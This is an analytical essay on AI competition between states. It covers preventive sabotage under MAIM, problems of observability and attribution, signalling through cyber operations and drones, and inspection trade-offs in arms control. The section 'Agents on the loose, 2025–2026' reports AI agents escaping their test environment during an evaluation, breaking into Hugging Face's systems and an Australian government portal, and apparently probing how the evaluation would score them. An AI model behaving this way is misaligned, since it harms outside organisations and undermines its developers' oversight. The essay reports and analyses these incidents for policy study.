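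The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows that a state can attack on ambiguous evidence. It is a less useful example of how leaders weigh such evidence, because many historians believe the Bush administration also wanted to remove Saddam Hussein for other reasons. If they are right, a better inspection report might not have stopped the war.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists hope that the temptation to attack could keep AI competition stable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They assume that a state in sole control of superintelligence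 could dominate every other state, and that its rivals would also be in danger if it lost control of the system. They argue that rivals would therefore sabotage a project to build such a system rather than wait, and that a government that expected sabotage would not start one.

Under MAIM, therefore, a state that is behind can deter one that is ahead. The United States and China could each threaten the other, since either could pull ahead, and any other state capable of sabotage could make the same threat. Unlike nuclear deterrence, in which a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, MAIM involves threatening to disable a project that has not yet harmed anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI race naturally produces this standoff, but that governments would have to maintain it.

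Their ladder of escalation starts with espionage. Next comes covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders spoil a training run. If that fails, a state can openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or the power stations that supply them, and then attack the data centres physically. The last step is broader hostilities. A state can begin with a small act that its target may mistake for a technical fault, and hold missile strikes in reserve.

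The threat can deter rivals only if they know what would trigger it. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain their escalation ladders to one another in advance. They also want inspections to help each side tell a bid for superintelligence from a data centre that runs chatbots for the public. AI systems might eventually do some of the checking. Under their proposal, developers would build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

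In Debs and Monteiro's terms, MAIM is meant to produce the peaceful case, in which the threat of attack deters an investment that everyone can see. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* compares it with an earlier proposal for an international ban whose members would be willing to bomb a "rogue datacenter" in a country outside the agreement. That proposal works only if outsiders can detect a level of AI progress at which intervening would still prevent smarter-than-human AI. MAIM also needs such a level but has no treaty to define it.

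Nuclear deterrence had a much clearer trigger. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is an obvious line to cross. There is no moment that both sides would recognise as the point when a training run becomes a bid for world domination. Hendrycks and colleagues might answer that governments could agree on a line, such as letting AI systems develop their successors with little human involvement. But a developer would cross that line during internal deployment, where outsiders can see very little.

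### Can a state see enough to know when to act?

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) gives the most detailed version of this objection, arguing that the United States and China could each easily misjudge how close the other is to superintelligence. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotage what was only a national cloud-computing project. Or it might miss a new model design and do nothing while China took a decisive lead.

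Arnold mainly objects that MAIM relies too heavily on chips, computing and data centres, which are what states can see best. The model of preventive attack helps explain why these are poor guides. Suppose a very large data centre would exist in 95% of cases where a rival was seeking superintelligence, and also in 80% of cases where it was only serving customers. Even a perfectly clear photograph of one would raise a suspicion of 10% only to just under 12%, because the data centre is almost as likely to exist in either case.

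Better algorithms, model designs and uses of data could be just as important, and they are harder to see. Arnold's example is DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released in January 2025. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them, and he cites a commentary suggesting that American intelligence agencies had given no warning. R1 was some way from superintelligence, and DeepSeek had published many of its methods, so this was a failure to follow a fairly open company.

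AI may also progress too fast for spies to report it. In what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "fast takeoff", AI would far surpass human ability within minutes, hours or days. Under MAIM, a state has to notice the change, decide what it means and disrupt the project before it is complete. If leaders doubt they would have time, they have a reason to attack early. Their rival can work this out and may attack first to avoid losing its own programme, so each side could act mainly because it fears what the other will do out of fear.

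The American and Chinese governments would not have equally good information about each other. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, several of them spread over many sites, but he considers their security so lax that Chinese spies may still have the easier job. American agencies face a closed political system and companies with close ties to the state, though they can examine the models that Chinese developers publish. The government with less information has to guess more, which may make it the more dangerous of the two.

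Monitoring could make matters worse. A spy who can check a laboratory's progress can probably also steal its methods, and the victim may not be able to tell which the spy intended. States that expect sabotage have a strong reason to hide their work and spread false information about it. Iraq hid its nuclear work after Israel bombed its reactor, and threats against visible data centres could lead governments to build less visible ones.

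Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated some of these problems. They wrote that states must be able to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. They think spying on and sabotaging a rival's AI project is relatively easy, and they expect AI-assisted verification to help later, when development may need less computing and fewer large sites. Arnold replies that nobody has built these verification tools, and that they might arrive only after AI has passed the point when states most needed them.

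Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend MAIM differently in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage any AI project that seemed an imminent danger to their survival, even if no one had designed a framework for it. If so, it is better to have measures that stabilise these threats than to leave them unmanaged. This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates a new danger, but it doesn't solve Arnold's problem, because a government still has to work out which projects are an imminent danger.

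How serious the objection is depends on what it would take to build superintelligence. If building it takes hundreds of thousands of chips at a few sites for many months, rivals would probably find those sites, and could gather evidence about their purpose through spies and defectors. MAIM might then discourage an open race. If the decisive step is a new method that a small group tests on a few thousand chips, or if it takes only days, rivals would probably learn of it too late. They might instead strike large, visible data centres that had nothing to do with it.

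### Three ways to avert an attack

Karl Mueller, an analyst at RAND, approaches the problem from the side of the state that fears an attack. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he notes that an attacker could aim at laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power lines, the models themselves, or the people who build and finance them. It could use missiles, hackers, saboteurs or assassins. He groups the possible defences into denial, punishment and reassurance, and all three are easier to compare if the model allows for failure. If *s* is the chance that an attack would stop the programme, attacking pays when

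*q* × *s* × *L* > *C*

Denial lowers *s*, an attack's chance of success. A state can shoot down missiles, harden its computer systems, conceal its facilities, or spread its work over enough sites that losing one does little damage. In the worked example, cutting the chance of success from certainty to one half raises the threshold for attack from 20% to 40%, so a suspicion of 31% would no longer be enough. But the defender pays for most of this in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever is left unprotected. Denial also does little against attacks that cost almost nothing. A cyberattack that costs 1 and has a one-in-ten chance of success is still worthwhile whenever suspicion is above 10%.

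Punishment raises *C*. The American and Chinese nuclear arsenals probably discourage either country from bombing the other's data centres on a large scale. Smaller attacks are harder to deter, because a threat to start a major war over a ruined training run isn't very credible. A threat to ruin one of the attacker's own training runs is more credible, but it may not deter a state that is losing the AI race, which Mueller compares to a chess player who would happily give up a rook to take the opponent's queen.

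To retaliate, a state also has to know who attacked it. Suppose retaliation would reduce the attacker's payoff by 30. If retaliation is certain, the threshold in the original example rises from 20% to 50%. If the victim has only a one-in-five chance of identifying the attacker, the expected loss is 6 and the threshold rises only to 26%. A government that sees a 31% chance of a hidden programme would then still attack. Mueller adds that attacks small enough to stay secret may achieve less, which makes them less tempting.

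Reassurance makes not attacking more attractive. Mueller cites Japan in 1941, whose leaders began a disastrous war because the alternative looked worse, and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in AI might feel similarly. He suggests that American and Chinese companies could share some technology or develop AI together, and that governments could make their programmes more transparent. If an attack would end cooperation worth 15 to the attacker, its losses would rise from 20 to 35, and the threshold would be 35%. Such benefits work best when they are ongoing and would stop if the other side misbehaved. Mueller expects reassurance to be slow between two governments with so little trust, since each will notice whatever confirms its suspicions and will believe actions more than words.

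These defences can work against each other. Hiding data centres makes them harder to hit, which lowers *s*, but it also gives rivals more reason to suspect a secret programme, which raises *q*. Sharing technology may calm a rival but also improve its ability to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues would put data centres far from cities to limit the deaths from a strike, whereas Mueller mentions that a state can make its threats of retaliation more believable by putting likely targets near civilians. A government would have to choose between limiting deaths and making its threats more believable.

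Mueller prefers measures that protect a state without alarming its rival, such as spare capacity and backup sites. He also considers the ability to trace an attack to its source plainly worth having. It supports threats of punishment and could keep a government from retaliating against the wrong country.

China may not want to attack. Mueller notes that it could let American companies go first, copy what works and then try to put the technology to better use. Spying would help it do this, but sabotage would destroy what it hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could make effective use of a powerful AI system developed by a private company. In either case, they would expect to lose less from an American lead than MAIM assumes.

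### What nuclear weapons would still prevent

The case for attack depends heavily on the belief that whoever builds the strongest AI first could dominate everyone else. James Fearon, a political scientist, disputes that belief in another chapter for Kreps and colleagues. Until nuclear weapons existed, a state had to defeat its enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A state with nuclear weapons can inflict terrible harm even if it is losing. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with the United States', yet its nuclear forces make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon argues that a large lead in AI would not change this.

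To escape retaliation, a state would have to destroy all of a nuclear-armed rival's weapons at once or stop every one the rival fired. Destroying them all would mean finding submarines, trucks and hidden stores at the same moment, then relying on thousands of pieces of equipment to work together in an operation nobody could rehearse. If AI gave the attacker an independent 95% chance of destroying each of 20 hidden launchers, the chance of destroying all 20 would be only 36% (0.95²⁰), and a single surviving launcher could destroy a city. The defender can lower the attacker's odds further by adding decoys, choosing locations at random, or disconnecting its command systems from outside networks.

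Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even less likely. Missiles can change course unpredictably or travel with many decoys. Even if a defence stopped them all, a state could smuggle bombs into the attacker's country or send them into its ports on underwater drones. Russia has already developed a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state that falls behind in AI has much less to lose than MAIM assumes. Lowering the loss in the worked example from 100 to 50 raises the threshold for an attack from 20% to 40%, so a suspicion of 31% would no longer justify one. The United States and China could tolerate more uncertainty about each other's programmes, because a mistake would not leave either defenceless. The same reasoning weakens MAIM as a deterrent, because a state's threat to sabotage a rival is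 less convincing when it has less reason to carry it out.

Fearon's argument covers only part of what governments fear. He expects AI to help armies seize or defend territory that matters less to a nuclear-armed opponent, and he considers its effect on a Chinese attack on Taiwan. His reasoning applies to states without nuclear weapons only if a nuclear-armed ally protects them. He also says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own against human interests. A government that fears a rival will lose control of its AI could therefore accept his argument about missiles and still want to stop the rival's project.

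He also accepts that AI could slightly improve the odds of a successful nuclear first strike, though success would remain unlikely. He doubts that a leader would launch one for that reason in peacetime. He sees greater danger in a crisis or the first days of a war, when each side might fear that the other was about to strike. Countermeasures could restore a state's ability to retaliate, but building them takes time and might create new dangers.

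In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite Fearon's case but warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to act in a crisis. AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments could disagree about which is stronger. Each might enter a war expecting to win. A cyberattack might also have already weakened one side's forces without its knowledge.

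These fears are why Mueller puts so much weight on what leaders believe. Leaders who think an AI system can disarm them may attack whether or not it can. In the worked example, a government that came to expect a loss of 1,000 instead of 100 would attack if it saw only a 2% chance of a secret programme, even though neither the technology nor the evidence about its rival had changed. It already put that chance at 10%, so it would attack without a warning sign.

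Public claims about AI could push expectations in that direction. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", although they think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Mueller advises a government that is ahead not to oversell its AI when a rival is nervous. He doubts that Washington could moderate expectations much, because companies have a stronger voice and need to persuade investors that the technology will change everything.

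## What do cyber and autonomous operations tell a rival?

Governments judge a rival partly by what its forces do. A missile deployment is fairly easy to interpret, because everyone can see whose missiles they are and what they are for. The victim of a network intrusion may not know who was responsible, or whether the intruder was spying, preparing an attack or running a test that went wrong. Autonomous systems add doubt, because a machine may do something nobody ordered.

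### What makes a signal believable

Any government can promise to defend an ally, whether or not it intends to. A costly signal is an act that would not be worth its cost to a state that was bluffing. Suppose a disputed island is worth 10 to a government that is willing to fight for it and 4 to one that is not. If sending missiles there costs 6 and persuades the rival to give way, the willing government gains 4 and the unwilling one loses 2. Only the willing government would send them, so the rival can infer from their arrival that the government is willing to fight. If sending them cost 2, either government would do it, and the rival could not tell which kind it faced.

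*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways of making a signal costly. A leader can sink costs by paying now for something such as mobilising troops, whatever happens later. Or he can tie his hands by creating a cost that he will bear only if he fails to follow through. For example, a president who publicly promises to defend an ally gives voters a reason to punish him if he backs down. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this carries a greater risk of war.

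NATO did both with its missiles in Europe. In December 1979 its members announced that they would accept new American missiles unless talks with the Soviet Union made them unnecessary. The announcement tied their hands, because a government that gave way to Soviet pressure would have looked weak at home and to its allies. From late 1983 the United States put Pershing II missiles in West Germany despite huge protests. The deployment sank both money and political support. Soviet leaders could see the missiles and knew who had sent them.

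Even a visible deployment may be a bluff. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising forces does more than send a signal, because it also improves a state's chance of winning, and that bluffing becomes possible once a model includes this effect. Spending more on a signal does not always make it more persuasive either. Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, compared formal alliances with nuclear states, which make it harder to back down later (tying hands), with the stationing of nuclear weapons on an ally's soil, which requires spending up front (sinking costs). The alliances appeared to deter attacks, but the weapons added no clear benefit. One possible reason is that nuclear states station weapons where the danger is already greatest, which would make the weapons look less effective than they are.

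### Why a cyber operation is hard to interpret

A cyber operation usually depends on the target not noticing it, or at least not knowing how the attacker got in. Preparing one may be expensive, but a rival that never notices the operation cannot infer anything from the expense.

If the rival does notice, it has to work out who carried out the operation and on whose authority. This is called attribution, and it can take months. In December 2020 investigators discovered that hackers had been inside the networks of several American government departments for much of the year. The US government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service in April 2021. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, expect attribution to be easier in a crisis, when there are few plausible suspects, but warn that a false trail laid by a third party could then do severe damage.

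A state that identifies an intruder in its networks may still not know the intruder's purpose. Spying on a network and sabotaging it both require access, which intruders often gain in the same way. In February 2024 American agencies said that a Chinese group had got into the networks of American energy, water and transport operators. The group had not yet disrupted anything, so the agencies had to infer its purpose. They concluded that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a future conflict, partly because its choice of targets did not fit ordinary espionage. China denied involvement.

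If a government wants its rival to know that it has access to the rival's systems, it must describe that access in enough detail to be believed, but the rival can then find and remove it. If the government stays vague, the rival can't tell whether it is bluffing. Gartzke and Lindsay give the example of Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian equipment for enriching uranium. It took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but defenders had patched their systems within weeks of its discovery. A missile, by contrast, stays about as dangerous after the rival has photographed it. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that cyber operations are far better suited to winning a conflict than to warning a rival away from one.

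A state with a reputation for skilled hacking may discourage serious challenges without revealing any particular operation, and some intrusions may take longer to remove than a crisis lasts.

### What secret acts can convey

A rival sometimes knows about an act that a state hides from the public. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots flew against American aircraft while Moscow pretended they were not there. American intelligence knew, but Washington also kept quiet because publicity might have brought demands for a wider war. The political scientists Austin Carson and Keren Yarhi-Milo argue that rivals can understand such acts and take them seriously. By sending pilots, Moscow showed that it would risk its own men for its allies, and by keeping them secret, it suggested that it wanted to limit the fighting.

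Gartzke and Lindsay accept that presidents have used covert action to convey their interests privately, as Richard Nixon did with the bombing of Cambodia. They argue that this works because discovery does not disarm the attacker, whose bombers can still fly once the secret campaign is known. The objection is strong against a threat that depends on one flaw in one network, but weaker against repeated intrusions, since a state that returns each time its rival throws it out at least shows persistence and a willingness to annoy.

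Some governments reveal secret capabilities. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long describe a trade-off between the political advantage of showing a rival a capability and the military advantage of surprise. They argue that in a long peacetime competition, a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it could duplicate that capability and doubts that the rival could develop a countermeasure. Gartzke and Lindsay report that during the Cold War the United States found ways to let Moscow know, without revealing the most important details, that it could sink Soviet missile submarines.

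By this reasoning, a government should keep quiet about its only way into an important network, but it has less to lose by revealing one it can easily replace. More states could easily replace lost access if AI makes software flaws quicker to find. Anthropic's disclosure of Mythos's skill at cyberattacks may be an example. It revealed a general ability rather than a specific flaw, so other governments could not remove the danger with a single repair. Such a disclosure may make a rival more cautious, but it does not show what the developer's government intends to do with the model.

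### Hidden access to nuclear command systems

Gartzke and Lindsay are sceptical of most warnings about cyberwar, but they make an exception for operations against nuclear command and control. Nuclear command and control consists of the early-warning sensors, command posts, communications and launch systems that a state needs to use its nuclear weapons. An intruder could spy on these systems or try to disable them.

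Nuclear deterrence depends on both sides having roughly the same idea of what a war would do to them. Suppose one state has secretly interfered with its rival's launch system. It believes only one in ten of the rival's missiles would work, while the rival still believes nine in ten would. In a crisis, each expects the other to back down and has what looks like a good reason to stand firm. The attacker can't correct its rival's mistake without revealing the interference and losing its access to the system.

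What happens next depends on whether there has been an intrusion, whether the target thinks it has found one, and whether it can fix the problem. Gartzke and Lindsay describe the possible outcomes as follows.

| | No intrusion | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Target detects nothing** | Deterrence holds | War becomes more likely, because the target overestimates its strength |
| **Target detects something it cannot fix** | The other side can bluff, or the target may strike before it loses its weapons | The attacker can demand concessions, or the target may strike first |
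| **Target believes it has fixed the problem** | A false alarm has made relations worse | The balance returns, but the target now has evidence of hostility |

Detection therefore removes the dangerous overconfidence, but it can also frighten the target into using its weapons early. Gartzke and Lindsay think the risk is greatest between unequal rivals, such as the United States and North Korea, because the stronger state can probably get into the weaker one's systems and the weaker one may not notice. They also consider the United States and China a dangerous pair, since each would be tempted to look inside the other's systems and might detect the other doing so.

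There is little public evidence on how often states attempt this. Gartzke and Lindsay cite CANOPY WING, an American Cold War programme to disrupt Soviet command systems, known from documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained. It relied mainly on electronic warfare and physical attacks. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, also stresses that gaining remote access to such systems is difficult in practice. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a study based on wargames, observes that most researchers agree the incentives are dangerous but don't yet know which routes from technology to instability are likely. The argument shows how hidden access could cause a war, but not that such a war is likely.

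### Drones and the signal of resolve

Sending a crew into danger is a costly signal in both of Fearon's senses. The government risks lives at once and ties its hands, because the public may demand retaliation if the crew dies. Sending a drone instead removes most of that risk and pressure. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American naval drone worth $130 million, and Donald Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board. The United States answered with a cyberattack instead of an airstrike.

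*Wargame of Drones* (2022) tested whether this was typical. Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly divided them into seven teams, each acting as an American military planning cell. The scenario involved two invented countries. Katunia, which was in a territorial dispute with an American ally called Dakastan, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage fell in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died. Everything else was the same, and each team had 30 minutes to write a plan.

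All three teams that had lost a crew proposed a military strike, and two of them would also have sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies, despite the danger of further fighting. None of the four drone teams proposed a strike. They preferred diplomatic protests, higher alert levels or a show of force. On one drone team, a participant joked about sending Katunia a bill, and the team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator". The teams that had lost a crew had angrier discussions, but players in both groups talked mostly about practical matters, such as how to prevent another attack without starting a war.

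Seven teams is a small sample, but the split is unlikely to be due to chance. If three of the seven teams were going to propose strikes whatever the type of aircraft, random assignment would have put all three in the crewed group only once in 35 times. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers about a similar scenario. On average, they chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone than when it was crewed, even if the crewed aircraft's pilot survived, which suggests that they were not reacting only to a death.

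Losing a drone creates less pressure to retaliate, so a crisis is easier to contain. But a rival that knows this has less reason to take the drone's presence as a sign of resolve, and less reason not to shoot it down. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders may be more willing to attack a rival's drones if they expect little retaliation. According to the Pardee School's *The Remote Revolution*, his later book argues that drones make confrontations more frequent but generally less intense.

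Governments have also had little time to agree on what attacking a drone means. *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, a paper from the American research organisation CNA, gives the example of an American underwater drone that China seized in 2016. China called the drone a hazard to navigation, while the United States called the seizure unlawful. CNA warns that such uncertainty makes it easier for a state to cross a rival's red line without knowing it.

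### When machines make decisions

A person flies a Predator drone from the ground. When an autonomous system acts, a rival must also ask whether anyone chose the action. An autonomous vessel that turns sharply towards a foreign warship might be carrying out a threat, following a general instruction in a way its commander didn't foresee, or malfunctioning.

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) used a wargame to examine whether a conflict could escalate at machine speed if machines were making the decisions. Its lead author, Yuna Wong, explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the game was set in a future where China dominated its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous systems.

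In RAND's wargame, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, although allies and rivals may not see replacing crews with machines as a weaker commitment. It judged that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

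To show resolve, some players gave their machines more freedom to act. In theory this commits a government, since a commander who has handed over a decision can no longer be talked out of it. But a rival would find the handover hard to confirm, because an officer can change a software setting in seconds and outsiders can't see whether he has. The rival may have to guess the setting from the machine's behaviour, perhaps after it has fired.

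CNAS (2024) considers whether uncrewed systems could display their level of autonomy through standard signals or markings. Such signals might prevent some accidents at sea, where both sides want to avoid a collision. They would be less useful in a confrontation, because a state could display a false signal.

### How far can such games be trusted?

Wargames let researchers watch people reason about situations that have rarely or never happened, but they don't show how often something would happen in a real crisis. Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that players may take more risks because they face no real consequences, and that games give them unrealistically little time to decide. All his players were on the American side, and most real decisions to retaliate would involve elected politicians. His method compares groups whose scenarios differ in one detail, so it can show that the detail affected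 their plans. RAND's exploratory game had no such comparison groups, so it can show how unintended escalation might occur but not whether the same people would have avoided it without autonomous systems.

Two real incidents offer some support for the drone findings, though they can't rule out other explanations. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Moscow publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

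There is less evidence on machines' intentions. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) comes closer to the question. It compared how 107 national security experts and language models played through a fictional crisis in which an American autonomous weapon misfires and causes Chinese casualties. The two groups broadly agreed but differed considerably in the specific actions they chose, so models are a doubtful substitute for human players. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states with AI players on both sides, and cautions that nobody yet knows what makes such players escalate. Running a game hundreds of times with models would solve the problem of small samples, but the results might reveal more about the models than about governments.

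### Agents on the loose, 2025–2026

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group, and estimated that the model had done 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions.

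As the company providing the model, Anthropic could see activity that the victims could not. This may make some AI-assisted operations easier to attribute than ordinary hacking, but an attacker who runs an open-weight model on its own machines leaves no record with the developer. Anthropic did not publish the technical traces that outside analysts would have needed to check its conclusion. A Chinese official could dismiss the report as an accusation by an American company, and a neutral government would have had to decide how far to trust Anthropic.

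The next year, AI developers' own agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, entered outside systems. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI disclosed this to the public and to European regulators. AI companies' agents have entered other outside systems too, including an Australian government portal. A company can treat such an entry as a technical failure, but a government would call it espionage if it found a foreign intelligence service in the same place.

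OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face case shows that even the owner of AI agents may take days to recognise their activity. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry that complained to Washington on 16 July, American officials could have asked OpenAI, received an honest denial and passed it on. Four days later they would have had to withdraw it, and Beijing might reasonably have concluded that the Americans had lied.

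Saying that a private company was responsible would not necessarily have helped either. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that learned to play the board game Go better than any human. These military writers repeatedly connected the company's abilities with American state power.

### Accident, test or attack?

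These categories can overlap. At Hugging Face, a test became an accident that looked to the victim like an attack. METR investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation would score them. METR could conclude this because it had evidence of the agents' reasoning and their messages to one another. Hugging Face's own systems would have shown only what the agents did there, without their reasons.

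A rival government would normally have to rely on indirect clues to judge whether an AI agent's intrusion was deliberate. It could ask whether the target was useful to a foreign military, whether the intruder stole or damaged anything, whether the activity stopped once the victim complained, and whether the agent's owner admitted responsibility before anyone accused it. None of these clues is decisive, because spies also avoid causing damage and a malfunctioning agent may enter a sensitive system by chance.

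A prompt admission is probably the most useful of these clues, though it would become less useful if attackers learned to copy it. Suppose a government initially thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. If owners promptly admit 70% of accidents and only 10% of attacks, a prompt admission raises the probability of an accident to 87.5%. If attackers learn that an admission protects them from retaliation and start promptly admitting half of their attacks, it raises the probability only to about 58%.

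Records of the agents' instructions and actions would be much better evidence, especially if a third party that both governments accepted could examine them. But the agents' owner would choose what to hand over, and the records could expose its methods or security weaknesses. The AI-incident channel that Washington announced in September 2026 could quickly carry a warning or an explanation to Beijing, but it could not by itself show that the explanation was true.

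Some proposals would deter dangerous AI projects with sabotage. A state that ruins a rival's training run as a warning needs the rival to notice the sabotage, identify who did it and understand what it must stop doing. If developers' own AI agents regularly cause similar damage by accident, the rival may miss the warning or mistake an accident for one.

### Signals that a rival could check

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), considers how governments and companies could make their intentions on AI more believable. It adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's. A sender bears instalment costs over time. It bears reducible costs at the start but can recover them later, depending on what it does. The table gives CSET's examples and an assessment of what a rival could confirm.

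| Kind of cost | CSET's examples | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, public commitments to test models | That a government or company made the promise, but not whether it keeps it |
| Sunk costs | Licensing and registration rules, large testing facilities | The text of the rules and the existence of the buildings, but not how officials use them |
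| Instalment costs | Continuing verification of AI systems, accounting for chips in data centres | A good deal, if it can see the records and compare them with the chips |
| Reducible costs | More interpretable models, work on industry standards, different design principles | Published standards and open models, but little about closed ones |

Public promises are easy to make but hard for a rival to check. A published US policy requires people to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force by autonomous weapons. A Chinese officer can read the policy but can't examine an American drone's software. The promise still has some value because breaking it could embarrass the United States, though only if the violation were discovered.

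Patell and Guest identify two further weaknesses in promises about powerful AI. A promise is credible only if the government would lose more than it gained by breaking it. If a lead in AI brought a gain of 100 and damage to its reputation a loss of 10, an aggressive government would promise restraint, wait until it had the lead and then attack. Intentions can also change, as Jervis noted, and a rival may expect the same leaders to become more aggressive once dominance is within reach.

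They think signals could help anyway, because a rival is unlikely to be certain of the worst. Suppose China sees a 60% chance that AI could give a country decisive power over others, a 70% chance that the United States would be that country, and a 50% chance that Washington would then use the power against China. Together these give a 21% chance of disaster, just above the 20% threshold for a preventive attack in the earlier example. A signal that lowered the last figure to 40% would reduce the total to about 17%, which is below the threshold, so China would not have to trust the United States to hold back.

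Spending on safety research or interpretable models would be a weak signal on its own. A developer that wanted only a more powerful model might pay for it too, since understanding a model better can help its owner use it. Testing facilities are similarly ambiguous because the same building could be used to make models safer or to measure how well they attack networks. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* acknowledges that not every signal is intentional and that companies may see the costs differently from governments. For example, a company might publish alarming test results to show that it is careful, and foreign officers might take them as a boast.

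Chip accounting is the most promising item on CSET's list. It requires a government to keep spending money and giving up secrecy, and a state that meant to cheat would have to falsify its accounts year after year. But the accounts would record only where the chips were, so they would not help much in deciding whether an agent that broke into a foreign network had been following orders.

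## Can openness make a state less secure?

A government that lets a rival count its chips gives up some secrecy, and the rival may use what it learns for other purposes. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this the main obstacle to limiting weapons. They argue that the more familiar explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete because a state can always prove its compliance by opening enough of its territory to inspectors. A theory therefore has to explain why a state would refuse to let them in.

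### A floor and a ceiling

In the model, one of two states could build a new weapon in secret, and the other could respond with a costly attack or arms build-up. Both would save money by agreeing that the first state will give up the weapon in return for better terms in their disputes.

The deal needs enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. It needs more monitoring if the weapon would greatly change the balance of power or if the state could build it quickly.

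A state's need for security limits how much inspection it will accept. Inspectors who check a military base for banned missiles also learn how someone might attack it. If they learn too much, their own government may gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal. The host can foresee this, so it will not let them in.

The numbers from the opening worked example can illustrate both limits. Mutual restraint was worth 3 to each state, and the floor was a one-in-three chance of detection. Now suppose that openly breaking the deal is worth 2 to the inspecting state if it has learned nothing. What its inspectors learn adds *g* × *m*, where *m* is the chance of detection and *g* measures how many useful secrets come with it. The inspecting state keeps the deal only if

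2 + *g* × *m* ≤ 3

If *g* is 1.5, the ceiling is 67%, and any chance of detection between 33% and 67% will support a deal. If *g* is 4, the ceiling is 25%, which is below the 33% floor, so no amount of inspection will support a deal.

Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether the host was complying, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the inspecting state would learn of a violation immediately and be no worse off than if it had never signed. Monitoring would not have to be perfect, though, because a state that cheated would risk losing the benefits of the deal.

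If a state can verify an agreement with its own satellites and spies, it doesn't need inspectors, and its rival reveals nothing extra by signing. When states do need inspectors, the trade-off between verification and secrecy is worst for small or dual-use technologies, which require close inspection, and for secretive governments that keep other secrets in the same buildings.

### The historical evidence

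Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships in treaties signed at Washington and London, but they never agreed to limit armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so foreign spies and newspapers could track it. An aircraft factory could switch from airliners to bombers, and only inspectors could have checked which it was making. Allied inspectors had done similar work in defeated Germany, and France wanted such inspections in any wider agreement.

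Britain refused inspections, partly because inspectors would have found its military stores nearly empty. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". British officials were worried about France as well as possible enemies. Britain had promised in the Locarno Treaty of 1925 to help France against a German attack, and French inspectors who saw the stores might have stopped believing the promise. American officials feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

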